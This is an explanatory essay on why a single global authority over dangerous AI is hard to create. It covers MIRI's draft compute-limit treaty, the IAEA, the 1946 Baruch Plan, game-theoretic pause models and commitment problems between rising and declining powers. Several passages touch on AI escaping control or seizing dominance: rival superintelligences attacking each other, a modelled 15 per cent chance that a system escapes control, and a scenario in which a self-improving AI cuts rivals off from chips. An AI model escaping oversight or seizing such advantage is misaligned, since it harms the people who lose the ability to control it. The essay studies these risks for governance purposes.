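# From rival great powers to a single checkpoint on dangerous AI: why it is hard to reach and how the attempt could start a conflict

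## What a single checkpoint is, and the world it would have to come from

A single checkpoint on artificial intelligence (AI) is one authority that must approve any dangerous AI activity anywhere in the world and can enforce a refusal. No such body exists. The idea comes from people who think that some future AI systems could cause a catastrophe that crosses every border, so rules inside one country cannot protect even that country. Most of them have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A checkpoint would be hard to create because the world is multipolar, meaning that it has several centres of power and none can compel the others. The two that matter most for AI, the United States and China, treat each other as rivals. The checkpoint would need the power to refuse either of them, and some ways of building it could start the conflict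 that its supporters want to avoid.

### What it would see, refuse and enforce

A checkpoint would need to detect dangerous activity wherever it happens, refuse permission for it, and enforce that refusal against anyone, including a nuclear-armed state that wants to go ahead. Many international bodies can monitor what states do, but hardly any can stop a great power.

The most detailed worked example is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose staff expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs, the computations that fit an AI model to its data. The treaty measures size in floating-point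 operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. The coalition would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and would be monitored during training. By the paper's figures, some existing models already exceed the ceiling, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴.

A limit on training is of little use unless inspectors can find the compute, meaning the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. So nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) outside monitored facilities. That much hardware costs about $500,000 at 2025 prices.

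Algorithms are harder to police. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the draft would no longer require approval for it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed 7.2-fold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more capable general AI, though they admit this is normally a bad idea.

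Automated AI research fits a single checkpoint worst. Once someone has trained a system that can do much of the work of AI development, a checkpoint that covers only training is too late. It would also have to control how people run the finished system, which Scher and colleagues concede takes more invasive measures. Their plan depends on stopping before that point. They judged it technically sufficient if governments adopted it in November 2025, and by their reasoning the margin for stopping in time has shrunk since.

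### What it is not

The nearest concept in philosophy, which Nick Bostrom named a "singleton", is broader than a single checkpoint. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world government, a dictatorship over the whole planet or, in principle, a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else.

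A checkpoint would not control taxes or borders, but that does not fully separate it from a singleton. To stop Washington or Beijing from doing something its leaders think national survival requires, it would need either more force than they have or their continuing consent. An authority with that much force would in practice be a singleton with a narrow official role, while one that relied only on consent would be a treaty, which its signatories could leave.

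Members of a single shared AI project build AI together, whereas a checkpoint permits or refuses the AI that others build. Without a checkpoint, a shared project is just one more competitor. Scher and colleagues put a halt first and include a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting it.

Governments could also regulate their own firms and inspect one another. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) forecasts a similar arrangement of overlapping institutions with different members and purposes, none with authority over the rest. It could be set up faster than a system that relies on binding treaties, which the paper predicts will be impossible on many AI issues in the short and medium term. Inspectors might learn a great deal. But if they found an alarming training run in a country determined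 to finish it, nobody would have the power to refuse it. Each of the other governments would have to decide for itself what to do next.

A single checkpoint could also come from dominance by one state. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "US National Project", in which the United States races ahead and establishes unilateral control over AI development worldwide. The dominant state would run a checkpoint for everyone except itself, which falls short of the definition because dangerous activity "anywhere" includes the enforcer's own laboratories. This is also the clearest case of an imposed arrangement, meaning a checkpoint that one state or coalition sets up and enforces on states that did not agree to it.

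MIRI's draft has a smaller version of the same gap. The United States and China are the first members of its Executive Council, and each checks the other largely by its own means. The result would be a checkpoint for a country like Brazil, but between the United States and China it would be a mutual inspection pact with no authority above either.

### The nuclear comparison

In spring 2023 the OpenAI cofounders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) still appeal to nuclear precedents in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, as part of a record of governing global risks that also includes infectious diseases.

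IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2025, visited more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, and drew conclusions for 179 states. *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (News, 2026) reports these figures, which the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, gave the Security Council in October 2026.

The IAEA has less reach over the most powerful states. According to its *Safeguards agreements*, 182 states had accepted comprehensive agreements, which cover all the nuclear material under their control, by May 2023. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have not. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige those five to accept safeguards, according to the Arms Control Association. They have instead signed voluntary agreements, under which the agency chooses among facilities that the state itself has put forward.

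The IAEA cannot refuse anything either. Under its Statute, the Director General reports non-compliance to the Board of Governors, which calls on the state to remedy it and informs all members, the General Assembly and the Security Council (Fisher, 2023). If the state still does not comply, the Board may suspend or end the agency's own assistance.

Iran's case has nearly reached the end of that procedure. Before June 2025 the IAEA calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far from the 90 per cent needed for a bomb. In June 2025 Israel, joined by the United States, attacked Iranian nuclear sites. The inspectors left for their own safety and have had no access to the key facilities since. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the UN Security Council (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers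 Iran to UN Security Council*). Observers saw the move as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto sanctions. On 17 September both countries vetoed an American draft, supported by 11 members, to extend UN monitoring of the Iran sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*).

Iran is not a great power, but having two as allies was enough to keep the Council from using force against it. Some governments instead used force on their own, and the agency lost its ability to monitor the uranium as a result. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* reports that Iran's envoy complained to the Council of a "double standard" that shields the aggressor. Whatever one thinks of the envoy, if the founders of an AI checkpoint exempted themselves, everyone it inspected would make the same complaint.

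### The argument for a checkpoint

The case rests on several claims, and a reader can get off at any of them.

The argument for a single checkpoint begins with the claim that some technology within reach would let one actor devastate everyone. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make a nuclear bomb. A few people would have destroyed cities even if nearly everyone else had behaved sensibly.

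He hypothesizes that continued development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals before they act, states have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves. By devastation he means destruction at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

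Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, saying only that nobody should be confident it is false. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way. Applying the hypothesis to AI also requires a view of how dangerous AI is. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty opens with the view that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone, anywhere, builds superhuman AI with present methods. AI researchers as a group are less sure. In a survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

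The next claim is that safety depends on the least careful actor. If ten developers each run an independent 2 per cent risk of causing a disaster that reaches everyone, the chance that all ten avoid it is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. If nine of them run no risk and the tenth runs a 20 per cent risk, the chance is almost the same, at 80 per cent. The chance that all ten avoid causing a disaster can never exceed the most reckless developer's own chance of avoiding it, so the caution of the other nine cannot make up for the tenth.

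The arithmetic is sound, but it does not show how many actors there are. Frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so few actors can build it at present, and a handful of governments might reach an agreement among themselves without a universal authority. Falling computation costs would increase the number of actors. How fast that number grows matters more to the case for a single checkpoint than any general principle about weakest links.

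One careless actor harms everyone only if the others cannot defend themselves, and here the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a useful model. They had rival superintelligent AIs in mind, not states. In their simplest version, the first system wins outright if the time it needs to attack is shorter than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to build a defence:

AT < LT + DT

As an invented example, if the lag is 15 days and a defence takes 10 more, an attacker that needs 30 days fails and one that needs 20 succeeds. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that a world with several such systems is safer for people than a world with one, because humanity could ally with whichever systems are friendly. They grant that long wars between AIs might kill human bystanders. Scher and colleagues answer that some weapons, perhaps biological ones, are far cheaper to use than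 to defend against, and that even where defence wins in the long run, there can be a dangerous gap before it is ready. The question is unsettled, and the answer may be different for biology than for computer security.

Advocates also claim that voluntary cooperation would come too late. Bostrom cites the Cold War, when both superpowers knew that they could annihilate each other. They could have cut the risk, and saved more than ten trillion dollars, by scrapping most of their warheads, but decades of effort produced only limited reductions. A new danger might leave only months to act. Barnett and Scher therefore want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development, before anyone agrees to use it.

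The same history also supports a milder conclusion, that some restraint has been possible without an authority that could refuse a great power anything. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Bostrom himself gives treaties and anti-proliferation efforts part of the credit for there being only nine nuclear-armed states. Some of this was probably luck, though nobody knows how much.

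Finally, the authority must be less dangerous than what it prevents. Bostrom acknowledges that if a hostile ideology or interest group captured a world authority, no neighbouring state could overtake it, take in its refugees or set a better example. He doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks overall, and he notes that his argument supports only a capacity to handle the very worst problems, not world government in general. Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative concentrates power too, since one to ten people at a private company might control the first superintelligence. This argument is strong if superintelligence is near. If it is decades away, the world would live with the dangers of the checkpoint long before it got any benefit.

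### The centres of AI power in late 2026

Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next closest actor would likely need a couple of years. These estimates are rough and now a year old, and they measure the time to reach the existing frontier, not superintelligence. They still explain a good deal of the politics, because a country that pauses alone loses its whole lead within months while its rival gives up nothing.

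Companies rather than governments build the leading AI systems. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the American side, while DeepSeek is among the best known in China. A checkpoint would presumably have to bind these firms through their governments, which regulate AI differently. The Carnegie Endowment paper contrasted China's binding rules, some of which officials had already relaxed for fear of stifling industry, with American reliance on voluntary commitments and the European Union's law that sorts uses of AI by risk.

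The chip supply chain is where a few countries have the most leverage. American firms, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms supply much of the specialised memory. Scher and colleagues' proposal relies on this concentration to track new chips. Washington has already used it against China through export controls, which it has revised repeatedly since 2022. Because so much of the manufacturing is in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, a dispute over AI could also merge with the dispute over the island.

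The middle powers could block a checkpoint in different ways. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could withhold supplies that a checkpoint needs to control. Britain and France have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the Security Council. India wants an approach to AI governance of its own. Russia has only a small role in frontier AI, but the Iran votes showed what it can block.

Scholars of international relations say that these states exist in anarchy, meaning that no authority above them enforces the promises they make to one another, so each must protect itself. This creates the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind, and all of them can end up worse off though none wanted a fight. John Herz named the problem in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is most severe when attackers have the advantage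 and when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

Jervis asks whether offensive measures can be told apart from defensive ones, and with AI this looks hard. The same data centre can train a medical model and a tool for cyberattack. An American programme meant only to reach superintelligence before a more reckless rival would look to Beijing like a bid for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for a country to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Attitudes matter as well. Bostrom remarks that even a world in which whoever strikes first wins would be much less alarming if the parties felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. The United States and China do not feel that way, though in September 2026 Washington announced a channel with Beijing for AI incidents.

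The dilemma also applies to the checkpoint's own machinery. An inspectorate that knows the location of every large cluster of chips also has a list of targets, and whoever controls a mechanism that can halt any data centre has a weapon. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their plan.

### Three routes

States could negotiate a checkpoint. Scher and colleagues would prefer that they do so in stages, but say the political will does not yet exist. Bostrom observed in 2005 that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew directly out of world wars, and he thought another catastrophe could speed such a development. Even in 1945, the great powers joined the United Nations only with a veto.

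One state could impose a checkpoint. Bostrom notes that, as far as the vulnerable-world argument goes, it would be enough in theory for one superpower to become dominant enough to force a remedy on everyone in an emergency. He had warned earlier that creating a singleton by force could be costly and risky in a multipolar world where other members have significant power. In Barnett and Scher's own judgement, the danger of war is high under a US National Project and low under their Off Switch, the plan they favour.

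A checkpoint could also grow out of a coalition. A few states would accept common limits, offer others security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and pressure those who stay out. MIRI's draft also expects most countries to follow once the United States and China lead, with sanctions for the reluctant and unspecified further means to disrupt anyone who still tries to build superintelligence. If both leading powers found the coalition, the checkpoint is negotiated between them and the rest of the world joins later. If the United States and its allies start without China, then China is the main state the coalition exists to restrain, and Beijing has strong reason to see it as a slower way of imposing a checkpoint.

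## Why great powers would resist handing over control

A government that accepts that AI is dangerous and has no wish to attack anyone could still reject a single checkpoint. It would want to know who appoints the people in charge, how they vote, whether it can block a decision against itself, and what it must give up before its rival gives up anything. Great powers came closest to negotiating such a body in 1946, over the atomic bomb, but could not settle these questions.

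### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to work out how the world could control atomic energy. The committee's consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought that inspection alone would fail. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would itself own all the world's fissionable raw material and run every activity with military uses. Countries could keep their own peaceful research and power plants, under licence and inspection. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the episode for lessons about governing AI and call this plan the most detailed American proposal of the period.

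President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present a plan, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work. He left more of the mining and refining to private industry and removed the veto.

Baruch addressed the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 (full speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). The authority he proposed would own or manage every atomic activity potentially dangerous to world security, and it could control, inspect and license the rest. It alone could research atomic explosives, because Baruch thought that only the best-informed body in the field would recognise misuse. The monopoly would also make inspection simpler, because a dangerous plant run by anyone else would be illegal whatever its purpose. MIRI's limit on unmonitored chips works the same way.

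Under the UN Charter the Security Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed, so each of the five could veto its own punishment. Baruch wanted no veto for any country that broke the atomic agreement, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how only once a control system was working and punishments for violations were in place.

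Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish its own violators under its own laws, and two committees under the Security Council would handle the rest. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (The Press, New Zealand, 1946) quotes Gromyko as saying that the veto "should be retained in any circumstances". The Dutch delegate, van Kleffens, replied by listing weapons bans that had failed. He said that thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and bacteriological warfare in 1925, but all the major states had continued the research (*Soviet's Proposal*, Papers Past).

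On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved the essentials of the American plan by ten votes to none, according to a US government chronology that the advocacy group ICAAD keeps online. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The approval was not binding, because the Commission's report went next to the Security Council, where Moscow did have a veto.

On 14 February 1947, Gromyko told the Security Council that the American proposals were one-sided and came from a wish to secure a monopoly in atomic energy for one country (UN Security Council, *Security Council Official Records*, 1947). He wanted the ban on atomic weapons straight away, with work on controls continuing alongside it, because he expected controls to take a long time to design even if the work went smoothly. He complained that eight months had already been lost. The two sides never resolved their differences. The Soviet Union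 tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the two arsenals grew from fewer than 20 warheads in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

### Votes and vetoes

Ten of the Commission's twelve members sided with Washington, and D. V. Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling organisation to be American in practice. A state that expects to lose most votes will care about its veto more than anything else in the charter, so Moscow wanted the Commission to answer to the Security Council, where it had a veto, and not to the General Assembly, where it expected even less support.

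Several Americans thought Baruch was wrong to make an issue of the veto. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, argued that a veto would mean nothing once the treaty was in force, because if any nation broke it the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including declaring war. The Commission's report noted that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence, according to a newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Zaidi and Dafoe agree with Wallace and add that Baruch stressed the veto so much in public that he could hardly compromise on it afterwards. Delegates were already privately calling the clause "unrealistic" on the day of his speech, according to Time's *international faces to the sun*.

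Wallace was probably right about the bomb, because Baruch and Gromyko were arguing over punishment, and no voting rule makes it safe to punish a great power. But the members of an AI checkpoint would have to make far more routine decisions, such as which training runs to allow, which new algorithms count as dangerous and where to send inspectors. A state could lose a great deal through these decisions even if everyone followed the rules.

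The effect of a veto would depend on what happens when members disagree. If projects go ahead unless the authority refuses them, a government could protect its own developers by vetoing a refusal. If projects need the authority's approval, either the United States or China could use its veto to freeze the other's whole AI industry. Each government would like its own laboratories' projects to go ahead by default and its rival's to need approval.

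### Who gives up what first

Baruch wanted the authority to survey the world's uranium and thorium as one of its first tasks. The Soviet Union would have had to disclose secret information before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have taken the survey results and then walked away, losing little. Wallace saw the problem at the time. He thought the Soviets' only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their progress and of their raw materials, and that Washington was asking them to give up both before it decided whether to continue.

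Gromyko's order of steps had the same fault in reverse, because the United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months with no inspectors to check that nobody else was building any. Dividing the process into smaller stages doesn't automatically help, because the two sides may disagree about how much each stage is worth.

Inspection would also have given an attacker a list of targets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have since analyzed this problem in arms control generally. Soviet leaders feared a strike on whatever the inspectors found, and openness could also have weakened the regime. But American commanders badly needed the information from inspections, as their surprise at the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 showed. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given Washington enough of it without looking like an existential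 threat to Moscow.

The United States and China would face a similar choice over AI. If inspections came first, Beijing would reveal where its chips are while American companies kept training models. If a halt came first, Washington would give up a lead of some months, trusting China's promise that it had no hidden data centres. Designers of staged agreements try to split these risks between the two sides. Even if the first stage is fair, though, the side that comes out of it stronger may later break the agreement.

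### The fear that a rival gains more

The Americans also worried about what the Soviets would learn from the talks themselves, including how few bombs the United States had. The worry had some basis. After Washington published the Smyth Report, an official primer on the bomb project, the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation, and the report helped Soviet scientists.

Many officials also felt too sure of their lead to trade it away. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked high-grade uranium and could not quickly learn to use the low-grade kind. He wrote in 1948 that it had neither the precision industry nor the scientists to come close to what the Americans had done, but it tested its first atomic bomb a year later.

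Washington's export controls on chips rest on a similar belief in a bottleneck. The belief may be better founded this time, since an advanced chip factory is much harder to reproduce than a uranium mine. But such a belief, correct or not, gives a government a reason to put off any deal.

### Why better diplomacy would not have saved it

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan failed for several reasons, more than one of which would have been enough by itself. Stalin had fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. By mid-1946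 the Truman administration, too, was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

They think a deal would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union content with junior status, fewer quarrels over Europe and Asia, or rough equality in both nuclear and conventional strength. Such equality would have made an even-handed bargain easier to find. They also admit that this is one case, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American.

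Still, for a few months in 1946 the US government officially proposed giving its most powerful weapon to an international authority. The recent war, the public's fear of the bomb and the prestige of the scientists had made an extreme idea respectable. But much of the support was shallow. Baruch and his team would accept a deal only if the United States made no substantial compromise, and they lost interest when Moscow refused.

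### Where AI differs

The disputes over voting, order and inspection carry over to AI almost unchanged, but Zaidi and Dafoe list several differences that make AI harder to control. Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, whereas companies develop most AI, which already has great commercial value worldwide. States can detect a nuclear test from abroad, but they have no comparable way to detect a training run. A country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, but there is no obvious point at which more AI capability brings little benefit, and so no natural place to stop. Finally, no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima has shown the public the danger.

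Other differences help. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did, and that less of what one gains comes at the other's expense. Relative strength probably helps most.

 

In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so any deal required it to give up a monopoly. China is some months behind the United States in AI, which is much closer to the equality that Zaidi and Dafoe thought might have saved a deal. This is the best reason to expect that negotiations over AI could go differently.

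### What governments and companies say now

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A year later President Trump again rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence.

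American officials do sometimes restrict AI at home. They rely on voluntary testing before release, but in June 2026 they imposed export restrictions on Anthropic over possible vulnerabilities in its Fable model, and the company temporarily closed access to it, Inc. Russia reported. So American officials object less to blocking a dangerous AI activity than to letting foreigners block it.

In July 2025, by contrast, Chinese Premier Li Qiang publicly proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. Chinese officials presented it as a way to coordinate rules and share AI with developing countries. It would have no power to stop a Chinese training run. Washington would also have reason to distrust a body based in China, much as Skobel'tsyn distrusted one he expected Americans to run.

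Smaller countries want stronger controls on AI. In September 2026 Finland and Norway led 22 countries in a declaration that AI must stay under human control, and Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for "responsible pacing". More than 30 political leaders have called for an international AI agency. These appeals put some pressure on the great powers, but Finland and Norway would give up far less by joining such an agency than the great powers would, because they have no frontier laboratory to place under it.

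Company leaders are also divided. Unnamed sources told the technology outlet The Information that Sam Altman had described three possible outcomes to OpenAI's staff in the week of 13 October 2026. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) summarises their account. One outcome was the IAEA-style body he had proposed in 2023, which would audit the most powerful systems before release and track the world's use of compute. Another, which Altman called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, would merge the main laboratories into one organisation modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics centre.

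The last was the "Eliezer plan", named after MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, one developer builds an AI that improves itself, grows richer than everyone else, and cuts its rivals off from chips. Altman called the plan "terrible" and said he included it only for completeness. The name is odd because Yudkowsky doesn't want anyone to build superintelligence.

Altman seems to prefer the IAEA model, which would depend on cooperation with China, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI plans to choose a position within a year. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* reports that he told staff OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors. Governments reason the same way about each other.

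### An authority that nobody could check

Altman's outcomes also differ in how much power they concentrate. An inspectorate would hold sensitive records and the right to refuse approval. A merged laboratory would hold the most capable AI in the world, so whoever controlled the laboratory would also control that AI. A single company with the same lead would have that control without answering to member governments.

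The authority Baruch proposed was closer to the merged laboratory than to an inspectorate. He wanted it to lead the world in atomic knowledge and to draw power from that lead as well as from the law. Oppenheimer's group had seen the danger that one state could be left with all the authority's reactors and other plants if the system collapsed. Its partial remedy, which Baruch kept, was to spread them among several countries.

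Placing copies of an AI model in several countries would make a monopoly less likely than keeping one copy in one place, but it would make theft more likely. Theft is a worse problem for AI than it was for nuclear reactors. A state that seized a reactor in 1946 would have gained only that reactor and, by Baruch's estimate, would still have needed up to a year to make a bomb. A state that copied a trained model's files would have the whole model at once and could run it on whatever chips it had.

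An authority that only enforces a halt avoids this problem, because it has no superior AI to misuse. It would still need people with the power to shut down data centres anywhere, and some government would have to trust them. Beijing may see little difference between a tyrannical authority and an American one. Both fears are reasonable, and both grow with the powers that would make the checkpoint effective.

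### When self-interest might be enough

All these objections assume that a state loses by stopping. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that this depends on how much its leaders fear losing control of superintelligence, and that states whose leaders fear it enough would each pause out of self-interest. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors, including Aguirre, work with the Future of Life Institute.

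In the model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing improves a state's odds of getting superintelligence first, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that the system escapes control. Pausing removes that risk. A state scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if anyone loses control. W is the winner's advantage, and at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. C is the harm from a catastrophe. The greater the technological uncertainty, σ, the less a lead or a sprint affects who wins.

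Take two equally strong states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82 per cent, and the bet is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This falls below 0.5 once C exceeds about 1.6, and then neither state gains by breaking a joint pause. For that to happen, leaders must think that the drop from losing the race to suffering a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as the drop from winning to losing.

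A state that expects its rival to race will pause only if C is above about 8.9. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each state believes about the other. Roussel and colleagues call this range "Trust". A checkpoint would help most here, since credible inspection could convince each state that the other will pause. Below 1.6 both states race, and above 8.9 they would pause without any authority.

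Changing the assumptions in their formulas moves both figures a good deal:

| Case | C needed for a joint pause to hold | C needed for both to pause whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps some benefit (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| One state ahead (capability gap of 0.2) | 3.6 | 16.4 |

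The last row, where one state leads, is relevant to the comparison with 1946. The leader loses fairly little by pausing, but the state behind wants to use the pause to catch up, so a joint pause requires a much greater fear of catastrophe than it would between equals. Roussel and colleagues call it "Subversion" when the leader pauses and the laggard races. On this point, their formulas are consistent with Zaidi and Dafoe's view that equality helps.

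The model simplifies the situation in several ways that matter here. It assumes both states face the same C, and Roussel and colleagues concede that differing beliefs could change the result. If Beijing put C at 5 and Washington put it at 0.5, Washington would race, and because 5 is below 8.9, Beijing would race too. The model also omits domestic politics, which strongly shaped Baruch's appointment and his plan. And a pause in the model still ends with somebody winning safely, so it resembles slow and careful development more than an indefinite ban. A government might accept slow development and still reject an authority that could refuse it permission forever.

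They cite several signs that leaders' fear is rising: opinion polls, open letters from researchers, the 28-country declaration at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The incidents of 2026 may have raised official fears since then, but nobody knows what value leaders in Washington or Beijing would give C, and the answer to the whole question depends on it.

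### Several institutions instead of one

States that will not hand everything to one authority might hand smaller things to several. After the Baruch Plan failed, governments set up the much weaker IAEA in 1957 and controlled proliferation through partial measures. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws the lesson that a single powerful monopoly on AI may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, contrasts Baruch's failure with the SALT agreements of the 1970s, in which Washington and Moscow limited their long-range nuclear weapons without setting any authority above themselves.

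Some of the pieces need no treaty. Aguirre wants every country to license AI developers, make them liable for harm, halt the most dangerous work and shut non-compliant companies out of its market. A country with a large market could influence foreign firms this way without other countries' agreement. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also plan an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on the private regulator that oversees American stockbrokers. Infobae expects it to start in late 2026 or early 2027. Meta and Nvidia oppose it, arguing that it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors, an objection similar to the Soviet complaint of 1947.

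If authority is spread across several bodies, states give up less sovereignty to each one, a veto in one does not block the others, and no single group of officials could seize control of the whole system. Bodies that share the benefits of AI could also lower W. In the model, a fall in W from 1 to 0.7 halves the fear of catastrophe needed for a joint pause. None of these bodies could refuse a determined great power, though a single authority might do no better.

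## Why promises made now may not hold after power shifts

Suppose the United States and China agreed on voting rules, inspections and the order in which each would make concessions. The terms would reflect how strong each side was when they signed. If AI then made one side much stronger, that side could demand better terms or ignore the old ones, and no higher authority could stop it. A government that expects to become the weaker side may turn down a deal that is fair today. In the worst case, it may decide to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

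### Why states fight when both would lose

War destroys things that both sides value, so two states should be able to find a settlement that leaves each better off than fighting would. If two equally strong states want the same prize, worth 10 to whichever holds all of it, each has an even chance of winning a war over it. The war does 2 worth of damage to each, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to each. An even split gives each of them 5, and a split of 6 and 4 is also better than fighting for both.

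The political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why rational leaders might go to war (Fearon, 1995, *Rationalist explanations for war*). One is private information. Leaders know more about their own strength and resolve than outsiders do, and they have reason to bluff, so one side may demand more than the other will accept.

A commitment problem occurs when a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later be able to gain by breaking it. This can happen even if the two governments know everything about each other and neither wants a fight, as long as one side is about to grow much stronger and nobody can make it keep its promises.

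In Fearon's model, a rising state makes a demand in each period, and the other state either accepts it or goes to war. Once the rising state is stronger, it demands as much as it can get without provoking a war, which is more than before. The declining state foresees this. The rising state would like to avoid war by conceding a great deal now, but it can concede at most everything at stake in the current period. If that would not make up for the declining state's later losses, the declining state does better by attacking at once, in a preventive strike.

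The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Before 1914, Russia might have wanted to promise Austria that it would not push too hard in the Balkans. Fearon thinks such a promise would have been "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing", because a stronger Russia could have pushed anyway and Austria would have had to give way.

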